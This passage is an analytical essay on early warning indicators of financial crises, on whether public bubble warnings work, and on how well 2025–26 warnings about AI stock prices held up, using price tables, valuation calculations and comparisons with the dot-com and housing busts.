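An earlier version of *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* tested several indicators on 25 crises in 27 economies. The share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments was extremely accurate in the last year before a crisis but less reliable further ahead. The credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending relative to the size of the economy has risen above its long-run trend, worked up to five years ahead. The final version, from 2013, also found the credit gap best at long range and debt payments best at short range. Property prices were most informative two to three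 years before a crisis, and economic growth was unreliable throughout.

In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) combined data on credit and asset prices from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They marked a country as overheated if its growth in business credit over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its share returns were in the top third, or if household credit and house prices met the same tests. The chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40% after these signals, compared with 7% in normal times. The chance within the first year was only 13 or 14%, so governments usually had time to act.

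The United States met the household test from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Baker's first warning therefore came when the credit data also showed danger. The 2002 signal counts as correct under Drehmann and Juselius's five-year limit on lead time, but it would be a false alarm under the three-year limit in BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018). The same article calls it unrealistic to expect any precision about timing, even from indicators that identify the risk correctly.

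### Whether governments should act on a 40% chance

About 60% of the overheating signals were false alarms, and the BIS puts the chance of a crisis after one of its own signals at around half. Scott Sumner is therefore right to worry that governments will act on bubble calls that turn out to be wrong. But governments should not necessarily ignore the signals, because whether to act depends on costs as well as probability.

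Greenwood and colleagues work through an example. They assume that a crisis costs one and a half years' output, and that forcing banks to hold much more capital would make it 30% less severe, saving 45% of a year's output. If no crisis is coming, the measure wastes 2%. The rule for sellers then gives a threshold of

2 / (2 + 45) ≈ 4%

a year. In normal times the chance of a crisis is a little over 2% a year, and after a signal it is 13 or 14%, so the signal changes the decision. In the study's own calculation, the best alarm on these assumptions would be one that a crisis follows within three years 31% of the time.

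The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 30%, and the economists admit they have no rigorous estimates of how well such measures work. If the measure made a crisis only 2.2% less severe, the threshold would rise to about 38% a year and the government should do nothing.

They also found that economic growth was close to normal in the three years after a false alarm, and take this as a hint that false alarms do little harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Sumner's worry is about what happens when a government acts on a false alarm, and the study does not separate the countries that did from those that did not.

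The choice of measure can reduce the disagreement. If a warning in 2002 had been wrong, stricter rules on mortgage lending would have done less harm to people outside the mortgage market than the higher interest rates that Sumner and Baker both opposed. A regulator could also start with a mild measure when the signal is weak and keep more disruptive ones for a strong signal.

### Whether a public warning can stop a bubble

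Officials could also tell investors that prices are too high, but such warnings have a poor record. Greenspan's 1996 speech did not stop shares from rising, and the Bank of Japan expressed concern about asset prices in the summer of 1986, more than three years before Japanese shares peaked.

*The Boy Who Cried Bubble* (Asako and Ueda, 2014) simplifies Abreu and Brunnermeier's model to two groups of investors. One group discovers the bubble as soon as it begins, and the other discovers it later and will be caught in the crash. As in the original model, investors don't know which group they are in.

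Suppose first that the authorities always issue their warning a fixed time after a bubble begins. An investor can then compare the date of the warning with the date she discovered the bubble and work out whether she found it early or late. Those who learn that they were late sell at once, the others expect this and sell too, and the bubble bursts. Since all investors can foresee this, they sell before the warning is due, and the authorities never have to issue it.

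Real warnings are less regular. In the second version of the model, a warning usually comes near the start of a bubble but may come long before or after it, so investors can no longer be sure which group they are in. A period in the model is the gap between the two groups' discoveries. Suppose an investor discovers the bubble in period 10 and, without a warning, would put her chance of being in the early group at 40%. By the model's formula, a warning in period 5 lowers that chance to 29%, because it suggests that the bubble began before she noticed it. A warning in period 15 raises it to 54%.

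The early warning makes investors sell sooner but does not end the bubble at once, and the late one encourages them to hold on longer. Most of the harm comes from the possibility that a warning is premature, so Asako and Ueda advise governments to issue fewer false warnings, even though they will then miss some bubbles. The authorities in the model do not choose when to speak, and the model does not show that ending a bubble makes people better off. But it gives forecasters a reason to be sparing with public warnings, because each false alarm makes the next warning less useful.

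### Warnings that prevent the crash

If a warning persuades people to act, they may prevent the crash, and the forecaster will look mistaken. Suppose a crisis would follow 40 out of 100 signals, but regulators respond to every signal and prevent half of those crises. The record will show 20 crises and 80 false alarms. The indicator is no worse, but its apparent success rate has halved. BIS similarly cautions that wider use of preventive measures may weaken the link between its indicators and later crises.

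A public warning can have the same effect on prices. If investors believe it when shares are only 10% too expensive, prices may fall by 10% and the boom will end there. The forecaster will have been right about value, and listeners will have avoided a far larger loss. But there will be no great crash on record to show that the warning was right, as with the most effective warning in Asako and Ueda's first version.

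Any forecaster whose predicted crash doesn't happen could claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence. Somebody must have acted on the warning, and growth in lending or prices should have slowed soon afterwards. The claim is stronger if similar countries that did nothing had a crisis. A forecaster can make it easier to check by stating beforehand what will happen if nobody acts.

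Shiller and Baker could not use this defence for their first warnings, because prices went on rising for years after both.

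## Judging the warnings about AI stocks

AI shares have fallen far enough to test several recent warnings, though nobody knows yet whether the fall is over. The Nasdaq Composite last set a record in October 2026. On 4 December it closed at 24,187, about 12% below that record, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,297, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 7.8% that day. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was missing its own revenue targets.

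### What the warnings claimed

Ray Dalio gave one of the earlier warnings in January 2025, when he told the Financial Times that the market resembled that of 1998 or 1999. He named no date, but taken literally, the comparison implied that the peak was between three months and a little over two years away. The Nasdaq had ended 2024 at 19,311.

On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, especially those of AI companies, and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown. This was weaker than a bubble call, because the Bank said only that a fall had become more likely, and it gave no date. Landoni and Wang point out that Goldman Sachs published a report the same day saying there was no bubble yet. The Nasdaq closed that day at 23,043.

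Michael Burry, who had made his name betting against American mortgages, was more specific. On 3 November 2025 his firm disclosed options that would gain value if shares in Nvidia and Palantir, a data-analysis company, fell. Both stocks closed at about $207 that day. The Philadelphia Inquirer says the bets run over the next few years. Burry wrote on X that he had paid $9.2 million for the right to sell Palantir at $50 a share in 2027, which gives his forecast a size and a deadline. He was closing his fund to outside investors at the time, and complained that his estimate of value did not match the market's.

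Dean Baker argued in the summer of 2025 that the big AI companies' share prices were very hard to justify. He repeated the argument early in 2026, when Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion, or about $198 a share. In *When Does the AI Bubble Burst?*, he admits of the title question, "I can't say I have a very good answer." He could find no event that had set off the collapse of internet shares in March 2000 or of house prices in 2006, so he saw no way to predict the next trigger. He had again moved some of his own savings out of the market.

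### The price record so far

The table compares prices at the time of each warning with those of early December 2026. For Dalio and Baker, the Nasdaq figure is the close at the end of the previous year. *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts* (Ivanov, 2026) gives Nvidia's price on the afternoon of 4 December, and the shares closed only slightly lower. *If Palantir Maintains Its Growth, Here's What Its Stock Could Be Worth* (Jadeja, 2026) gives Palantir's price on 1 December.

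| Warning | Measured by | Price then | Price now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio, January 2025 | Nasdaq | 19,311 | 24,187 | +25% |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | Nasdaq | 23,043 | 24,187 | +5% |
| Burry, November 2025 | Nvidia | $207 | $139 | −33% |
| Burry, November 2025 | Palantir | $207 | $164 | −21% |
| Baker, early 2026 | Nvidia | $198 | $139 | −30% |
| Baker, early 2026 | Nasdaq | 23,242 | 24,187 | +4% |

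At these prices, the calls on single companies pass the price test, but the calls on the whole market fail. The Nasdaq never closed above 24,000 in 2025 and is now higher than that, so every warning about the index from that year still fails. A further fall of only 5% would put the Nasdaq below its level on the day of the Bank's warning, but it would have to fall 20% to drop below its level on the day of Dalio's. Someone who sold after the Bank's warning and held government bills has given up very little, since the interest nearly matched the index's gain.

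The price test, strictly applied, counts a fall on any later day. The Bank's warning passed within two days, when the Nasdaq dropped to 22,204 after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs. Dalio's warning passed in April 2025, when an earlier round of tariffs sent the index down to 15,268. Both falls soon reversed, and neither had much to do with the price of AI shares, so the latest prices are a better guide.

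Opinions of Burry's bet have changed with Palantir's share price. In August 2026 the headline of *Michael Burry Is Short Nebius and Palantir* (Moadel, 2026) said his case "looks broken". Palantir reached a record $212.94 in mid-October (*Palantir-Aktie -7%*, 2026), then fell to around $140 in November (*Palantir-Aktie*, 2026). On 6 November *Palantir Shed Nearly 20% Over 12 Months* (Sirois, 2026) reported a large loss over the year, but by 1 December Jadeja found the shares flat over twelve months. Part of that difference comes from the starting price, because Palantir had dropped steeply in the weeks after Burry disclosed his bet.

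Burry's call can pass the price test even if his bet loses money. He was right that Palantir would fall, but the stock would have to fall another 69% to reach $50, the level he bet on. Unless it does, or he sold the options earlier at a good price, he will lose most or all of the $9.2 million.

Some of the decline also had causes that neither Burry nor Baker predicted. 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed its accounts were late because of serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and said senior managers had failed to report relationships as its rules required. Without the loss on the day of that news, Nvidia's shares would be 27% below their price at Burry's disclosure instead of 33%, so his call passes either way. The yield on ten-year government bonds has also risen, from about 4.1% at the disclosure to 5%. Higher yields reduce what distant profits are worth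 today, and would have lowered the price of fast-growing companies even without a bubble.

The index built on The Economist's articles stood at 97% for September 2026, a month before the Nasdaq's record, but the researchers released that reading only after the fall had begun.

### The comparison with 2000

*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column of 22 November, covers seven large technology companies that were already listed during the internet boom. It compares how far each fell from its 2000 high by the end of that year with how far each had fallen from its 2026 high by the date of the column.

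| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall is 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. The S&P 500 lost almost 15% from its high in 2000 and 12% in 2026. Investors moved into other shares in both years. Utilities and makers of household goods rose by more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares had gained 24% since late April 2026. Mackintosh finds it hard to say from these figures alone that one episode was a burst bubble and the other was not.

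Younger companies fit the pattern too. CoreWeave, a data-centre operator, listed its shares in 2025. Their price more than quadrupled and then fell back to where it had started, according to Коммерсантъ's *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026), which summarises the rest of the column.

The comparison works less well for the market as a whole. By the end of 2000 the Nasdaq had lost 51% from its peak, four times as much as it has lost so far in 2026. All seven companies also survived the internet crash, so the sample leaves out the many companies that went bankrupt.

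Mackintosh himself stresses that the internet crash led to a recession, which brought a second deep sell-off in 2001, and that no recession has followed this time. The 1990s boom also continued after a worse scare than the present one. The Nasdaq fell almost 30% between July and October 1998 and then more than tripled. Anyone who declared the bubble over that October would have been seventeen months early.

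Even a much deeper fall would not prove that shares had been overpriced. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, reports research concluding that a severe correction is possible whether investors have been speculating or pricing AI rationally. If nobody knows how profitable a new technology will be, reasonable people can pay a high price for it and then lose heavily when profits turn out to be poor.

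### Whether profits justify the prices

Baker argues against Nvidia's price by calculating the profit it would require. Investors who expect a 10% yearly return need the company's $4.8 trillion value to reach about $12.5 trillion in ten years (4.8 × 1.1^10). He assumes the shares will then trade at 20 times earnings, which he considers high for a mature company. Nvidia would therefore have to earn about $620 billion after tax in 2036, almost 15% of the profits the Congressional Budget Office projects for all American companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns about 4.6% of American companies' profits today.

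Baker calls that outcome possible but unlikely. Investors who take such a risk should want a higher return, perhaps 15% or 20% a year. He says Nvidia would then need 25% or 30% of all profits, but by his own method the figures are about 23% and 36%.

The calculation leaves out dividends and share buybacks. If Nvidia pays out 2% of its value each year, that value has to grow by only 8% a year, and the profit required in 2036 falls to about $520 billion.

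Nvidia's existing profits are a bigger problem for the argument. In June 2026 the market analyst Tom Essaye put the shares at about 21 times expected earnings, slightly below the S&P 500's 21.5 (金融界, *这正是互联网泡沫破裂的方式！”分析师警告*, 2026). At that multiple, the share price of a little over $200 implied expected profits of roughly $240 billion a year. Profits would have to grow 10% a year for a decade to reach $620 billion. At December's price of $139, the target falls to about $440 billion and the required growth to about 6% a year. That is demanding for such a large company, but many investors would find it plausible.

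So the dispute is mostly about whether the $240 billion will last. Nvidia's profits depend on other companies continuing to build data centres. Essaye thinks low multiples on the leading AI shares may mean that investors already doubt this will continue. If Google cancelled ten data centres, he argues, Nvidia and the makers of memory and networking chips would all lose large orders. A share can look cheap at the top of a boom because analysts expect the boom's profits to continue. Micron, a memory maker, traded at only about 10 times expected earnings in June, after its shares had risen 770% in a year. By late November they were 53% below their high.

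Palantir's price requires much more growth. The shares trade at 232 times the past year's earnings, according to Jadeja. By Baker's method, those earnings would have to grow by about 40% a year for ten years. Analysts expect earnings to more than triple in the coming year. The shares cost 67 times those forecast earnings, which would then have to grow by about 24% a year. Palantir's revenue rose by 96% over the past year while its share price barely changed, so the shares are now much cheaper relative to sales.

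Goldman Sachs argued in January 2026 that higher profits, rather than higher valuations, had produced most of the S&P 500's 18% return in 2025. It predicted further gains, and by 4 December the index was up about 7% for the year. Landoni and Wang add that the S&P 500 without the big technology companies traded at even higher multiples than the full index, so enthusiasm for AI could not alone explain the high prices.

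They also set out a calculation by the investor Harris Kupperman of how much AI revenue the companies paying for the data centres need to break even. He spread 2025 spending of $400 billion over an assumed ten-year life for the equipment, which gives a cost of $40 billion a year. With a profit margin of 25% before that cost, the companies need $160 billion of AI revenue a year. The industry's revenue at the time was perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion.

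That revenue has since grown a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion in September. Together they bring in more than two thirds of what Kupperman thought the industry needed. But his figure covers only one year's spending, and he assumed the equipment would last ten years, which is generous because the chips it is built around may last three to six. If the equipment lasts five years, the break-even revenue doubles to $320 billion.

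### Doubts about shares and doubts about the technology

A bubble call on AI shares is not a forecast of how capable AI will become. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting political questions) had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

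Most of Todd's own predictions were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September of that year. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

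Forecasters could also be too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast progress. They put actual progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. Share prices depend much more directly on revenue and profit than on test scores, and Todd suspects that he was too optimistic about revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined $100 billion a year by July, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by the end of 2026. But Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion, and OpenAI's sales have barely grown since September.

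Some sceptics wrongly predicted that the businesses behind AI would struggle. The writer Ed Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked these claims against the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and Alphabet and Microsoft also grew quickly. Even if Meta's shares halved because investors had overpaid, Zitron would still have been wrong about its sales.

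Most people who call AI shares overpriced accept that the technology works. James Chanos, who bet against the energy company Enron before its collapse, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI "is real and probably will be very important", but that many companies claiming to be great AI businesses will not be. In *Will Gravity Pull Down the AI Bubble?*, Baker asks how much of the benefit Nvidia, Alphabet and the others can keep. He points to cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which force American companies to compete on price. Rapid progress can make that problem worse, because customers get better and cheaper models while the sellers' margins shrink.

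Burry compares the AI giants to Cisco, which made much of the equipment that carries internet traffic. Its shares rose more than twentyfold between the start of 1996 and the peak in 2000, then lost over 85% in three years. The company survived and is profitable today, and the number of people using the internet kept growing after the crash. Burry's remark that OpenAI is "the next Netscape" is a similar comparison, since the internet flourished after Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, had lost its market.

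On 4 December 2026, an index of chip shares fell by 6.4%, while shares in Anthropic, which had listed on the Nasdaq weeks earlier, rose by more than 4% to a record, 每日经济新闻 reports. Investors were deciding which companies would profit from AI, and showed no sign of losing faith in AI itself.

The two questions are still connected, because if AI had stalled in 2025, the profits investors were counting on would have become much less likely and Baker's case would be stronger. Faster progress than expected should therefore lower confidence in an overvaluation claim somewhat, though it cannot refute one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) notes that investors who bought American technology shares in March 2000, just before the internet crash, and held them had beaten the wider US market by the end of 2025. They had to wait a very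 long time, though, and Baker and Burry make no claim about returns over 25 years.

### How far the comparisons with internet shares and housing go

The AI spending boom looks like the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. American investment in telecommunications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000 and then shrank for several quarters, according to 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026). The same article cites a European Central Bank estimate that big American technology companies could spend as much as $5.5 trillion by 2030.

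The companies spending on AI are much stronger than those of 2000. Many internet firms then had no profits and collapsed as soon as investors stopped buying new shares. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have large profits from other businesses, and can slow their spending if AI disappoints. But they would do so partly by ordering less from Nvidia, so their strength gives Nvidia's shareholders little protection.

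Debt has become more important as the boom has gone on. Late in 2025 Landoni and Wang described the boom as financed largely by shareholders' money, which limits the danger to the financial system, but warned that around $1.5 trillion of borrowing could follow. In 2024 Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies past bubbles, dismissed the idea of a dangerous AI bubble, but he changed his mind because the spending outgrew the technology companies' cash flow. He cites a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana that Meta is developing with debt held off its books in a separate entity. The arrangement reminds him of the years before 2007.

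The International Monetary Fund has identified another weakness in circular deals, where a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In October 2026 it counted 14 such deals, 凤凰网 reports. They used nearly $1 trillion of shares and debt to support about $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one company in such a deal cannot pay, its suppliers lose both a customer and an investment.

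Baker, in *The AI Bubble, Like the Housing Bubble, Is a Big Problem*, thinks the comparison with housing is close. He attributes the recession to the spending lost when the housing bubble ended, and considers the financial crisis secondary. Home building fell from 6.7% of the economy at the end of 2005 to 2.4% in 2010, a drop equal to about $1.3 trillion a year in today's economy. An end to data-centre building would cause a similar kind of loss, and shareholders who felt poorer would also spend less.

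He has less evidence of overvaluation this time. In 2002 he could point to slowing rents and a record share of empty rental homes. The equivalents for AI would be idle data centres and falling prices for computing time, but he cites neither in his posts. Shortages of electricity and building permits may also limit overbuilding, whereas American builders could add houses quickly in much of the country.

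The losses would also fall on different people. In the housing bust, families who had borrowed most of the price of their homes lost them to foreclosure, and banks lost money on the loans. Investors who bought AI shares without borrowing can lose only what they invested. Shareholders, including many people saving for retirement through pension funds, would take the first losses, followed by the private lenders who have financed data centres. Those lenders have weaker security than a mortgage bank. American house prices eventually regained their old peak, so owners and lenders who could wait got their money back, but a chip bought in 2025 will probably be obsolete by 2031, even if demand for AI is strong.
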